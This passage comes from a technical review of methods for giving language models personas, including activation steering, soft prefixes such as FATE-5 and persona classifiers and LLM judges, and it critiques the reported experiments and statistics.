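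The test used a direction for a concise persona, 35 Chinese prompts and a model with 0.8 billion parameters. At a strength of 0.7, steering one layer shortened the answers by about 19 characters, from an average of roughly 200. Spreading the strength across layers shortened them by another 19 characters (p = 0.003).

Shorter answers are a poor measure of success here because steering too strongly also shortens them. Zhao found that single-layer strengths between about 0.3 and 1.0 were usable. At 1.5, answers collapsed to 42 characters, although the internal measures of the persona kept improving. Spreading the strength may have shortened answers only because it acted like stronger steering. In a separate run, raising the single-layer strength from 0.7 to 1.0 shortened answers from 185 to 145 characters, more than spreading did. Comparing the two methods at equal text quality, as Izawa and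 colleagues did for their insertion points, would have shown whether spreading itself made a difference. On a second small model, even ordinary steering did not significantly shorten answers (p = 0.22).

The direction may also be imprecise. Zhao took it from the model's state at the end of a persona description, without subtracting the state for a neutral description. Vectors for other personas reportedly retained 94–99% of the concise vector's effect, but this percentage compares raw scores, and a random direction retained 93% on the style measure by the same calculation. Relative to the unsteered model, the "honest" vector had about 60% of the concise vector's effect on style, and the "skeptical" vector had about a third. These vectors are more specific than the paper suggests, though their effects still overlap considerably.

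### Why one stored vector can't replace persona text

If a persona prompt shifts the model's internal state by a certain vector, it might seem possible to store that vector and delete the prompt. Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, tested this with role prompts such as "As Warren Buffett, give advice". For each combination of persona and task, Xu recorded the state h with neither, with only the persona, with only the task, and with both. The sum of the separate effects gives a prediction for the combination:

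h(both) ≈ h(neither) + [h(persona) − h(neither)] + [h(task) − h(neither)]

Xu replaced the real state at the last position of the prompt with the predicted one and measured how much the probabilities of the next ten words changed, using KL divergence, which is 0 if nothing changes. In Gemma-2-2B, the median was 0.0004 at layer 6, 0.033 at layer 10 and 0.371 at layer 14. The predicted state is therefore a good substitute in the early and middle layers, as long as the persona text remains in the prompt.

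Inserting a stored prediction hardly works without the full persona description in the prompt. Xu replaced long descriptions with "a thoughtful person" and inserted the stored prediction at layer 14. The median divergence from the answers given with the full description fell only from 3.05 to 2.84. Even inserting the exact state from the full prompt lowered it only to 2.64. Inserting the prediction at three layers gave 2.81, and inserting it at seven layers gave almost no benefit (3.04).

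Later words attend to the persona text itself. The model stores keys and values for every prompt position in every layer, and each new word can take different information from them. A word about software might draw on "reliability" in an engineer's description, while the next sentence draws on something else. The stored vector changes only the last position of the prompt, and the other positions still hold information from the description of a thoughtful person.

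A second test supports this explanation. Xu counted how many of 24 answers contained at least one expression typical of the persona, such as "single point of failure" for the engineer. With the full prompt, 16 did. Subtracting the persona's effect at the last position left 15, but deleting the persona text left only 1. Inserting the predicted sum while keeping the text gave 14. The subtraction result shows that the text alone was enough to produce the expressions, which undermines Xu's view that the 14 confirms the sum carries persona content.

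This result does not rule out other uses of vectors, which work in ways that Xu's stored vector does not. A soft prefix and PsychAdapter's dummy position leave keys and values that later words can attend to, cross-attention reads the persona vectors again at every word, and ordinary steering keeps adding its vector throughout the answer.

### The layers where personas separate

In *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025) looked for the layers where models distinguish personas most clearly. They gave three models statements that did or did not match each of 14 personas, including the Big Five traits, political views and ethical theories. At each layer, they compared the hidden states at the last word of the matching and non-matching statements. The distance between the two groups was largest in the final third of the 32 layers.

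Part of this increase may come from scale, since values in the residual stream tend to grow from layer to layer. For agreeableness in Llama 3, the distance rose from 0.4 near the bottom to 27.6 at the top. The silhouette score, which compares the gap between groups with the spread within them and so does not depend on scale, rose only from 0.50 to 0.79. The groups were already fairly distinct at the bottom, perhaps because the statements used different words.

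Cintas and colleagues also searched the 4,096 numbers of Llama 3's last layer for those that best identified each persona. The five ethical theories shared 17.6% of the numbers, compared with 7.6% for the five personality traits and 9.4% for the four political views. Changing these shared numbers could affect several personas at once. But the researchers note that they found only correlations and did not alter the numbers to see what the model would write.

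The final layers may be poor places to insert a persona signal, even if they are good places to detect one. The heads that Izawa and colleagues identified in Llama were in layer 14 of 32, well before the region where Cintas and colleagues found the clearest separation in a closely related model. A signal added in the middle layers can still influence attention and the later layers, which can adapt it to the sentence. After the last layer, the model only calculates the word scores, so a fixed vector added there would act much like a one-hot code joined to the output layer.

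## Five conditioning methods tested on the same personality profiles

Separate studies of persona methods use different models, traits and scores, so their results are hard to compare. *FATE-5* (Cho, Kim and Cheong, 2026) compares five methods for making a chat model talk according to the same Big Five profiles, each given as five numbers from 0 to 100. The methods are prompting with Big5-Scaler, steering directions, PsychAdapter, DPG, and the team's own soft prefix, also called FATE-5. The researchers ran all five on the open 2024 models Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and OLMo-2-13B.

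### From five scores to 64 prefix vectors

FATE-5's encoder is a two-layer network that turns the profile b into 64 vectors:

E(b) = (s₁, s₂, …, s₆₄)

These vectors form a soft prefix to the conversation, and the chat model stays frozen while the encoder learns.

The encoder's first training signal is a dialogue loss, the negative log-probability of a reply given the profile and the preceding message. About 30,000 of the training replies come from Big5-Chat, with one trait set high or low and the other four treated as neutral. Another 16,000 are PANDORA comments, labelled with their authors' own scores. Training ran for 3,000 steps of eight examples each, enough to cover about half of these replies.

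Cho and colleagues found that this loss alone encodes the profile only weakly. A reply's probability depends mostly on its subject, which has little to do with the writer's personality. They therefore added a second loss based on questionnaires.

### Training on questionnaire answers

The survey loss trains the model to answer two Big Five questionnaires, the BFI and the IPIP-NEO-120, as someone with the requested profile would. No human answers exist for arbitrary profiles, so the researchers calculate them. One BFI item for extraversion, which Føllesdal and Soto (2022) quote in *The Norwegian Adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2*, is "Has an assertive personality". The answers run from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For a requested extraversion of 80, the calculated answer is

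round(1 + 4 × 80/100) = round(4.2) = 4

The model receives the prefix, the statement and a request for a single digit. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to "4". A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39, and a probability of 0.9 gives 0.11. If agreeing with an item indicates introversion, the scale is reversed and the target answer becomes round(5 − 3.2) = 2.

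After a warm-up of 300 steps on dialogue alone, the encoder minimizes

L = 0.6 L_dialogue + 0.4 L_survey

For any requested extraversion between 62.5 and 87.5, the rule for calculating answers gives a 4 on every item that measures extraversion positively. The survey loss therefore distinguishes only five levels of each trait, and any finer control has to come from the PANDORA scores or from the encoder's interpolation between levels.

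### Preference training for naturalness

The prefix made the model's conversation less natural, so the team added a second stage. For each of 200 random profiles, the model with its prefix wrote five candidate utterances. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, rated how natural each one was and estimated the speaker's five traits. Each candidate then received a reward:

reward = naturalness − λ × (error between estimated and requested profile)

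With λ = 1, an utterance with a naturalness of 75 and a trait error of 10 scores 65, while an equally natural one with an error of 20 scores 55. The highest- and lowest-scoring candidates for each profile form a training pair.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses these pairs to train LoRA weights, which adjust the chat model while the prefix encoder stays fixed. The loss is

L = −log σ(0.1 × [Δ(better) − Δ(worse)])

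where Δ is the change in an utterance's log-probability since this stage began. Both changes start at zero. The loss falls as the better utterance gains probability relative to the worse one.

### Trait accuracy and naturalness in conversation

To test each method, the researchers had two conditioned speakers with independent random profiles talk for ten turns. Each topic was meant to bring out one trait, such as a stressful deadline for neuroticism. Three language models then judged which speaker showed more of that trait, so random guessing would be right half the time. They also rated naturalness from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted these ratings to a scale from 0 to 100. Each method produced 100 conversations with each chat model.

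For each method, 59 crowdworkers rated ten conversations with Llama-3-8B, about 20 times each. They read a description such as "outgoing, talkative and energetic" instead of the trait's name. Each table cell gives trait accuracy in percent, then naturalness.

| Method | Llama, people | Llama, LLM judges | Gemma, LLM judges | OLMo, LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 73.3 / 74.4 | 63.7 / 39.4 | 65.3 / 54.1 | 51.3 / 39.8 |
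| Steering | 78.5 / 20.2 | 77.3 / 2.6 | 74.3 / 7.9 | 80.3 / 21.6 |
| PsychAdapter | 71.2 / 53.6 | 77.0 / 14.7 | 78.7 / 28.2 | 69.7 / 21.0 |
| DPG | 69.9 / 66.2 | 66.7 / 33.8 | 63.0 / 34.8 | 69.7 / 26.9 |
| FATE-5 | 78.7 / 67.8 | 75.3 / 43.0 | 76.3 / 39.1 | 72.7 / 45.4 |

Steering made traits easy to recognize but badly degraded the conversation. FATE-5 made traits about as easy to recognize and kept the conversation far more natural. Averaged over the three models, the LLM judges rated FATE-5 nearly as natural as prompting (42.5 versus 44.4), and its trait accuracy was much higher (74.8% versus 60.1%).

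Accuracies in the high 70s may be close to the practical maximum. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, two random speakers differ by less than 20 points on a trait 36% of the time. A judge who guessed in those cases and was always right in the others would be 82% accurate.

The human results can't rank the methods on trait accuracy. Each method had only ten conversations, so one conversation that every rater misjudged would lower the score by about ten points, more than the gap between FATE-5 and prompting. Steering's low naturalness is much less likely to be due to chance.

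The LLM judges rated naturalness 18 to 39 points lower than people did. On the original scale, people gave FATE-5 an average of 3.7 out of 5 and the LLM judges gave it 2.7. People also rated prompting 6.6 points higher than FATE-5, while the LLM judges rated it 3.6 points lower.

Cho and colleagues defend the use of LLM judges on the grounds that the judges' ratings correlated at 0.84 with people's across the 50 shared conversations. But those 50 include the steering conversations, which both people and LLM judges rated poorly, and a few very bad texts can produce a high correlation. The correlation is therefore better evidence that LLM judges can detect broken text than that they can choose between FATE-5 and prompting. The table also has no row for a model without a persona, so it doesn't show how much each method reduced naturalness.

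### How the rivals were built and tuned

Steering's poor naturalness depends partly on the chosen strength. As in *PERSONA* (2026), the team added directions for all five traits throughout the middle half of the layers. They tried a few strengths, excluded those that produced degenerate output, and chose the one with the lowest loss on held-out training text. That loss measures neither trait accuracy nor naturalness. FATE-5's preference training directly rewarded both, although a different language model did the scoring.

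Adding five directions at once can cause interference between traits. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) describes this problem and trains each direction on internal states that already include the earlier shifts. This gave higher personality scores than simple addition at the same perplexity.

In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) measured how stronger steering affected emotion and fluency in texts from Llama-3.1-8B. Raising the strength from 0.55 to 0.80 in all layers increased the share of texts with the intended emotion from 72.7% to 92.4%, but lowered fluency from 4.5 to 2.4 out of 5. Prompts with examples produced the intended emotion in 87.3% of texts, with a fluency of 4.6. The team concluded that prompting was the most effective method overall for both emotion and personality.

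Two members of that team later helped overturn this conclusion. In *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026) measured steering strength relative to the distance between a model's average states for a trait and for its opposite, then increased the strength until a classifier no longer rated the text as fluent. With this wider search, steering expressed Big Five traits more strongly than a detailed personality prompt in 11 of 14 models, by 3.6% to 16.4%. Combining steering with the prompt, which Cho and colleagues did not test, beat either method alone in 13 of 14 models.

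Other papers also report mixed results for steering. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that steering reduced coherence to 49.3, compared with about 88 for prompting, and that the steered models often strayed from the user's question. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), which selects the layers to steer, reports that its method largely preserved fluency.

A fairer comparison sets a minimum text quality and then measures how strongly each method can express a trait, as Izawa and colleagues did for insertion points. *Persona Dosing* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a minimum coherence of 75 out of 100. Ordinary steering directions reached average trait scores of 41.9, 64.0 and 68.2 in three models. The paper's own method, which reached 75.1, 82.3 and 86.0, replaces the fixed direction with a trained network that uses the model's current state and a description of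 the trait to compute a shift. These averages cover evil, sycophancy and hallucination, so they don't predict Big Five results, but they show that the damage to the text depends on how a model's internal state is changed.

Cho and colleagues' versions of PsychAdapter and DPG also differ from the originals. Their PsychAdapter adds a vector to the residual stream in each middle layer, whereas Vu and colleagues supplied keys and values at a dummy position and also trained LoRA weights. Cho and colleagues' DPG computes its weight changes directly from the five personality scores, whereas the original generates them from each layer's input, with the scores written in the prompt. Cho and colleagues rebuilt both methods to work with continuous scores and trained them on the same dialogues and for the same number of steps as FATE-5. This makes the comparison more even, but the results are not evidence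 about the original systems.

### Recovering the profile with a questionnaire

In the second test, the researchers checked whether a conditioned model would report the profile it had received. They used two questionnaires not used in training, TIPI and BFI-2, and phrased the items conversationally. They calculated the root mean squared error (RMSE) between requested and reported scores for 25 random profiles. Separately, they raised one trait from 0 to 100 while holding the others at 50, and correlated the requested and reported values. The last column of the table gives the range of these correlations across the three models and two ways of phrasing the items.

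| Method | Error, Llama | Error, Gemma | Error, OLMo | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 20.7 | 18.0 | 25.4 | 0.65 to 0.94 |
| Steering | 28.8 | 28.6 | 26.8 | 0.15 to 0.78 |
| PsychAdapter | 28.8 | 39.8 | 27.3 | −0.10 to 0.76 |
| DPG | 28.5 | 30.8 | 28.7 | 0.20 to 0.74 |
| FATE-5 | 10.5 | 8.9 | 12.4 | 0.97 to 0.99 |

Always reporting 50, regardless of the profile, would give an expected error of 100/√12, or 28.9, and reporting random scores would give 100/√6, or 40.8. Steering and DPG did little or no better than always reporting 50, and PsychAdapter on Gemma was close to random.

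FATE-5's lead is large, but it was the only method trained to answer questionnaires. Applying its training rule perfectly to five-point items would produce an error of about 7.2 from rounding alone, so its best result of 8.9 is close to what the rule itself would give. The new questionnaires also overlap with older ones. According to Føllesdal and Soto, 18 of the BFI-2's 60 items are identical to BFI items and another 14 are revised versions. The results with conversational phrasing do show that FATE-5 learned more than how to complete one fixed prompt.

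On OLMo, steering had the highest trait accuracy in conversation, 80.3%, but its questionnaire error was only about two points lower than that of always answering 50. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found the opposite pattern for fine-tuning, which shifted extraversion strongly on a multiple-choice questionnaire but did less well on open answers and in a classifier's analysis of writing style. Questionnaire scores can therefore understate a change in how a model talks, or show a larger one than a reader would notice.

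### What each part of FATE-5 contributed

Cho and colleagues removed or replaced parts of FATE-5 on Llama-3-8B and repeated the conversation test with the LLM judges.

| Version | Trait accuracy | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Full FATE-5 | 75.3 | 43.0 |
| No survey loss | 51.3 | 34.2 |
| No preference training | 71.3 | 37.5 |
| Numeric prompt with preference training | 60.0 | 48.8 |
| Numeric prompt alone | 69.0 | 46.2 |
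| Imitating the better utterance instead of DPO | 69.7 | 41.3 |
| No trait term in the reward (λ = 0) | 62.7 | 19.4 |
| Double weight on the trait term (λ = 2) | 78.7 | 32.5 |

Without the survey loss, trait accuracy fell almost to chance. The prefix still had 64 vectors and entered at the same place, so a suitable insertion point was not enough on its own. Training on questionnaire digits changed how the model spoke in conversation.

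Yet the rebuilt PsychAdapter and DPG reached 77.0% and 66.7% on the same model after learning from the dialogues alone. The soft prefix seems to have needed the extra signal more than they did, perhaps because it can act on the text only through attention. The team did not train the competing methods with the survey loss, so it is unclear how much of FATE-5's questionnaire lead comes from the prefix and how much from the training.

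The case for the encoder over a simple prompt is weaker. Cho and colleagues credit the encoder with a 15.3-point gain in trait accuracy, which comes from comparing the two versions with preference training. Without that training, the encoder was 2.3 points more accurate, and the prompt scored 8.7 points higher on naturalness. With 100 conversations, an accuracy near 75% has a standard error of about four points, so the 2.3-point difference could easily be due to chance.

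The numeric prompt lists each score with a short description, such as "Extraversion: 60/100 (moderate)" followed by "outgoing, energetic, and socially enthusiastic". It scored higher than Big5-Scaler on both measures, although two of the three researchers created Big5-Scaler. The numeric prompt requires no training, and it scored 6.3 points lower than full FATE-5 on accuracy but 3.2 points higher on naturalness. It would have been a stronger prompting baseline for the main comparison.

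Removing the trait term from the reward lowered naturalness as well as trait accuracy, even though the reward then depended only on naturalness. The team explains that the judge could give only five different grades, so most sets of candidates ended in ties. Only 37 of the 200 profiles yielded a usable pair, compared with 198 when λ was 1. Having fewer pairs would explain a smaller improvement, but naturalness fell well below its level before preference training. Overfitting is a likely reason for the drop. If training still ran for 200 steps of eight pairs, each pair came up about 43 times instead of eight. The average utterance was only 12 tokens long, compared with 36 for the full method.

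### Questionnaire answers and behavior

FATE-5's survey loss helped in conversation, but other studies show that a persona can change how a model describes itself without changing its behavior much. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) prompted 12 models to be agreeable. Self-reported agreeableness rose strongly (a regression coefficient of 3.95), but sycophancy hardly changed (0.03, p = 0.67). They measured sycophancy by how often a model abandoned its answer to a moral dilemma after a user expressed the opposite opinion.

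Questionnaire items may simply be easy to recognize. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared questionnaire answers with the probabilities that eight models gave to realistic replies to users. Two questionnaires' rankings of a model's Big Five traits had an average correlation of 0.77, but the correlation between the longer questionnaire and the reply probabilities was 0.26. When the researchers rewrote items to make the trait less obvious, the models' answers became less consistent. Prompts that assigned a demographic persona shifted the questionnaire answers in the direction expected from human data but had no such effect on the reply probabilities.

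Broad traits predict particular actions only weakly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, therefore also asked 11 models about their intentions and attitudes in specific tasks. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, these answers correlated with behavior at 0.40 on average across risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, while the best Big Five correlations were at most 0.07. When they were in separate conversations, only two models still showed a clear positive correlation between answers and behavior. Adding persona descriptions made self-reports more stable in 75% of the model-task combinations tested, but did not restore the correlation with behavior in any of the other nine models.

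Questionnaires written for language models can have this problem too. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) uses items about habits specific to language models, such as unsolicited disclaimers. The models' self-reports still correlated at only 0.09 with human ratings of their answers. LLM judges agreed with the human raters much better, at 0.51.

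In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique (2026) tested persona prompts by assigning traits to simulated customers who booked hotels and restaurants. On a questionnaire, the trait prompts scored an average of 4.89 out of 5 for the intended traits. But in the conversations, introversion scored 1.04 out of 5 and being closed to experience scored 0.08. These scores were low partly because an LLM judge had to name the three most visible traits, and any other trait received zero. Introverted and closed customers did write differently, using about seven or eight words per turn, compared with 12 to 37 for the others. Asking which of two speakers shows more of a trait, as in the FATE-5 test, might have picked up this difference.

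Trait levels can also be set by measuring the trait in the model's answers. Jin and colleagues scored a model's answers to ten questions at several steering strengths, fitted a rising curve, and used it to find the strength needed for a requested score. On ten new questions, the average error was 4.7 to 6.2 points on a 100-point scale. For sycophancy in Qwen3-8B, requests of 20, 40, 60 and 80 produced average scores of 12.9, 37.1, 56.3 and 80.5. The errors cover only the levels each model could reach during calibration, 14 to 22 of the 28 requested. A single LLM judge, GPT-4.1-mini, both set the scale and measured the result.

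## How persona classifiers are built and used

Most of the scores in the experiments above came from a second model that read the generated text, either a persona classifier trained for the purpose or a chat model acting as a judge. Its mistakes become part of the reported result, so researchers need to know how often it is wrong and on which texts.

### From labelled texts to a classifier

Researchers build a persona classifier from positive texts, which express the persona, and negative texts, which don't. They balance the two groups, train a network on most of the texts and measure its accuracy on the rest.

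Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *A Pre-training Based Personalized Dialogue Generation Model with Persona-sparse Data*, trained a classifier to detect whether a reply in Chinese dialogue shows the speaker's persona. Their personas were profiles from the social network Weibo that listed a person's gender, location and interests. They sampled pairs of replies and profiles and labelled them by hand, collecting 1,044 pairs in which the reply showed the profile and 1,044 in which it contained nothing personal. They trained BERT on 80% of the pairs and used 10% for validation and 10% for testing. The classifier was right 75.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The test set had only about 209 pairs, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 70% to 81%.

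Balancing the groups stops a classifier from scoring well by always giving the more common answer, as it could by always answering "introvert" on PANDORA. But a classifier trained on balanced data treats the persona as equally likely to be present or absent, which is wrong for ordinary text. A rule-based script found persona-related content in only 16% of the team's 5.44 million dialogues. If only 16% of replies show the persona, Bayes' rule lowers a classifier's 70% probability for a reply to 31%.

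The choice of negative examples determines what the classifier learns. Zheng and colleagues used impersonal replies as negatives and don't mention using replies that fit someone else's profile. Their classifier could do well by detecting any personal detail, and might accept "I live in Beijing" from a speaker whose profile lists Nanjing. Adding mismatched pairs of replies and profiles to the negatives would force it to compare the reply with the profile.

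### Three designs

With a separate yes-or-no classifier for each persona, as in the 2019 story experiment, a text can match several personas or none. This suits traits that occur together, and adding a persona takes only one more classifier. But separately trained classifiers may differ in strictness, so their scores are hard to compare.

A single classifier over all personas gives probabilities that add up to 1, so a higher probability for one persona leaves less for the others. This helps to separate similar personas such as "humorous" and "sarcastic". But the classifier has to assign a neutral text to one of the personas unless the researchers add a "none" class, and they have to retrain it to add a persona.

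In the third design, which Zheng and colleagues used, the classifier takes both the persona and the response as input, so it can in principle be applied to personas that were not in its training data.

Li and Deng (2021), in *Bilateral Personalized Dialogue Generation with Contrastive Learning*, combined the second and third designs. Their classifier reads a reply along with the profiles of the user and the robot, and decides whether the reply reflects the user's persona, the robot's persona or neither. They trained and tested it on about 10,000 rounds of dialogue, with the three classes in the ratio 1:1:3. Its accuracy was 90.2%, compared with 60% for always answering "neither". It cut errors by about three quarters relative to that baseline, compared with half for Zheng and colleagues' classifier.

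Even this comparison favors the newer classifier. Its labels appear to come from a rule-based script, so the 90.2% measures agreement with the script's rules, which are probably easier to learn than human judgement. Li and Deng's persona score also adds the probabilities of the user's and the robot's classes, so a reply that mentions only the robot's hometown can get the maximum score on a measure meant to reward consistency with both personas.

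### Eleven trained characters

*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) built classifiers for personas that had been trained into a model's weights and so need no label during generation. The team trained three small chat models to adopt 11 personas, including sarcastic, remorseful, poetic and loving. For each persona, they wrote about ten first-person statements about the character. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered questions in character, and preference training taught the small model to favor those answers over its own. The small model then generated 12,000 reflections on its character and conversations with a copy of itself, and was trained on these too.

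To identify the personas, the team fine-tuned ModernBERT, a text encoder, separately for each of the three chat models, because the models expressed the same persona in different ways. A persona classifier trained on one model's answers may therefore not work as well on another's. The training answers came from models with a persona prompt, models with a steering direction, and models that had completed the first stage or both stages of character training. All of them answered the same 500 questions, so the topic of an answer gave no clue to its persona. The team labeled each answer with the persona it had requested, whether or not a reader could recognize that persona in the text.

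Maiya and colleagues report F1 scores. For each persona, precision is the share of texts assigned to it that really belong to it, and recall is the share of its texts that the classifier finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In one test, the original chat model answered a question in its usual neutral tone, and the character-trained model then responded to "Tell me more". The classifiers recognized the persona of the second answer with a macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over all personas) of 0.95 for Llama, 0.86 for Qwen and 0.95 for Gemma. With only the first stage of training, the scores were 0.79, 0.66 and 0.84.

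In another test, the team added instructions, such as telling the model to stop role-playing and respond naturally. Models given their persona by a prompt often went back to sounding like an ordinary assistant, while the character-trained models mostly kept theirs. A high score here means that the persona is hard to remove, which is not always desirable, since a user who asks for a neutral tone may want one.

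### The same characters as e-mail agents

Other researchers later tested ten of the 11 personas with the same classifiers. On ordinary chat questions, macro-F1 was 0.94 for Llama, 0.86 for Qwen and 0.91 for Gemma. The researchers then ran the same models as agents, giving each one a task and a list of tools. The model requested tool calls and got simulated results until it sent an e-mail. The classifiers read only the body of that e-mail, and macro-F1 fell to between 0.29 and 0.55.

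The e-mails still showed some of the character. They scored between 0.18 and 0.26 after the first stage of character training, compared with close to the chance level of 0.09 without any.

The drop may occur because the models express less character when they work as agents, or because the classifiers, which were trained on chat answers, miss the character in an e-mail. If people read a sample of the e-mails and named the personas, their answers would show how much each explanation contributes. The models may also write plainly in any e-mail, agent or not, which the researchers could check by requesting e-mails in an ordinary chat. A similar difficulty arises with human writing. Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026) reports that researchers determined people's traits less accurately from texts that a language model had edited.

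### Classifiers in training and generation

Besides scoring finished text, a classifier can supply part of the training loss. Prabhumoye and colleagues penalized their story generator when its sentences didn't convince the persona classifiers. Zheng and colleagues added a different kind of classifier to their generator, separate from the one that scored its replies. It reads the conversation so far and estimates the probability α that the reply will involve the speaker's persona. This number then controls how much persona information reaches the decoder:

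merged signal = α × persona + (1 − α) × conversation + conversation + earlier words

The total loss includes this classifier's error with a weight of 0.5. A word-matching script labeled the classifier's training data, so the classifier learned when people tend to mention personal details. It doesn't check whether the generated reply contains any.

Users can also set α themselves. In randomly chosen conversations, target accuracy was 12.9% with α at 0, 32.8% with the predicted α and 84.6% with α at 1. On a scale from 0 to 2, human raters gave persona consistency 1.00 with α at 0 and 1.25 with α at 1. Replies by real people scored only 1.02, since people seldom mention their gender or city in any given message. With α at 1, a generator can therefore express its persona more often than a person would, but coherence with the conversation fell from 1.54 to 1.30.

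The third use is choosing among outputs. Li and Deng's generator produces 20 candidate replies, and a second classifier, with an accuracy of 80.4%, estimates how well each fits the conversation history and the two profiles. The system picks the reply with the highest value of

log p(reply | message, history, profiles) − 0.3 × log p(reply fits history and profiles)

Because of the minus sign, the better a reply fits the personas, the lower the system scores it. Li and Deng derive the sign from mutual information, which favors replies that depend on the user's latest message over replies that would suit these two speakers at any time. If two candidates have log-probabilities of −10 and −10.2, and the classifier gives them a 90% and a 30% chance of fitting, their scores are −9.97 and −9.84, so the system picks the reply that fits worse. This may make replies more specific to the message, but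 it works against the stated aim of selecting a more personalized reply.

A system that wanted a stronger persona would add the classifier's log-probability instead. It could even do so at every word, because Bayes' rule gives

p(word | earlier words, persona) ∝ p(word | earlier words) × p(persona | earlier words, word)

Suppose the generator gives "lovely" a probability of 0.3 and "dubious" 0.1, and the classifier rates the text as skeptical with probability 0.1 after "lovely" and 0.6 after "dubious". Multiplying the two probabilities for each word gives 0.03 for "lovely" and 0.06 for "dubious", so "dubious" goes from a third as likely as "lovely" to twice as likely. The generator's weights don't change, but the classifier has to run on many possible next words and judge unfinished sentences.

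Researchers who choose outputs with a classifier need a different one to score them. For example, a classifier might wrongly accept 20% of the texts from a generator that ignores the persona. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 candidates passes is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or 98.8%. If the same classifier then scored the selected texts, they would have nearly perfect target accuracy without expressing the persona. Li and Deng used separate classifiers for selection and scoring.

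### Correcting for classifier errors

If researchers know a classifier's error rates, they can estimate how many texts really express the persona. Suppose the classifier is right 80% of the time both on texts that express it and on texts that don't. If the true share is θ, the classifier accepts a share

o = 0.8θ + 0.2(1 − θ) = 0.2 + 0.6θ

Solving for θ gives

θ = (o − 0.2) / 0.6

An observed rate of 70% therefore implies a true rate of 83%, and an observed 35% implies 25%. The errors pull both results toward 50% and shrink the difference between them from 58 points to 35.

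Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the general formula, which comes from research on medical tests:

θ = (o + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here q₁ is the share of positive texts that the classifier accepts, and q₀ is the share of negative texts that it rejects. Researchers estimate both from a calibration set, a sample of texts that people have labelled.

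With the 80% classifier, an observed rate of 15% would imply a true rate of −8%, which is impossible. The classifier should accept 20% of the texts even if none of them express the persona. In a small sample, the shortfall could be due to chance. With 1,000 texts, it almost certainly means the classifier's error rates on these texts differ from those on the calibration set.

In Zheng and colleagues' results, the classifier's error rates must have varied between the texts it classified. Target accuracy ranged from 7.8% to 94.2% across their generators and two sets of test conversations. If the error rates were fixed, the classifier would have to reject at least 92.2% of negative texts to give the lowest score and accept at least 94.2% of positive texts to give the highest. Its accuracy on a balanced test would then be at least 93%, but it was 75.5%. If we assume 75.5% accuracy for both classes,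 the correction turns the two scores into impossible values of −33% and 137%.

Different conversations can't be the whole explanation, because the scores for the random conversations alone would require an accuracy of at least 88%. The generated replies may have been easier to judge than the hand-labelled ones, with some generators writing plainly impersonal replies and others mentioning a hometown in nearly every one. If so, the uncorrected scores are closer to the truth than the corrected ones.

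Even when the error rates do carry over, the correction adds uncertainty. Suppose the 80% classifier accepts 70% of 1,000 texts, and its error rates come from 100 positive and 100 negative calibration texts. The estimated true rate is 83%, with a margin of about 12 points either way under Lee and colleagues' variance formula. If the error rates were known exactly, the margin would be 5 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when q₀ + q₁ − 1 is small, which means the classifier is barely better than chance.

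Researchers who can collect 200 human labels may do better to skip the classifier and have people judge 200 of the generator's texts directly. By Lee and colleagues' formulas, calibrating a classifier that is equally accurate on both classes can give a more precise estimate than direct human judgment only if the classifier is at least 85% accurate. None of the seven LLM judges they tested on human votes from the website Chatbot Arena was good enough.

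A calibrated classifier saves more labor if researchers use the same calibration set for many generators. This works only if the classifier makes the same errors on every generator's texts, but Zheng and colleagues' classifier evidently did not. It is safer to have people label a random sample of each generator's texts. If their acceptance rate on the sample is 12 percentage points higher than the classifier's, the researchers add 12 points to the classifier's rate for that generator.

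### Chat models as judges

A chat model can judge personas without training texts because a prompt can describe the persona and the scale. Its errors still need checking, and Lee and colleagues' correction applies to it in the same way.

Maiya and colleagues used GLM 4.5 Air as a judge to find out which traits their models favored. They gave a model two adjectives from a list of about 150, told it to adopt one without revealing which, and had the judge identify the choice from the model's answer. From 25,000 such choices, they calculated an Elo rating, the kind used in chess, for each trait. The three models' trait rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 before character training and 0.87 after training for the loving persona.

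This suggests that the training moved the models toward the same character. But GLM 4.5 Air also wrote the in-character answers the models learned from, so it may be especially good at recognizing its own affectionate style. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that their model-based evaluations risk being circular, and they recommend adding human raters and other judges.

Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?*, published in November 2026, compares chatbots with human readers. Ten people and six chatbots rated writers' personality traits from 140 self-descriptions in German. Seventy people wrote half of the texts, and seven language models wrote the other half, answering ten times each.

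Human readers and chatbots could both draw conclusions about personality, but their ratings differed. The chatbots tended to rate human authors higher on openness and self-esteem than the human readers did. The human readers scored the language models higher than the human authors on every trait, especially emotional stability. The study's best-known figures, 83% for people and 67% for chatbots, measure how often the raters could tell whether a person or a language model had written the text.

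A judge that rates everyone too high on openness can still put two texts in the right order, so comparing two speakers, as in the FATE-5 test, avoids some of this bias.

Human ratings also depend on what the readers know. In *PersonaLLM* (2023), people recognized some Big Five traits in model-written stories with up to 80% accuracy, but their accuracy dropped significantly when they knew that an AI had written the stories. Researchers who use human labels to calibrate a classifier therefore have to decide what to tell the readers.

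### Scoring every sentence

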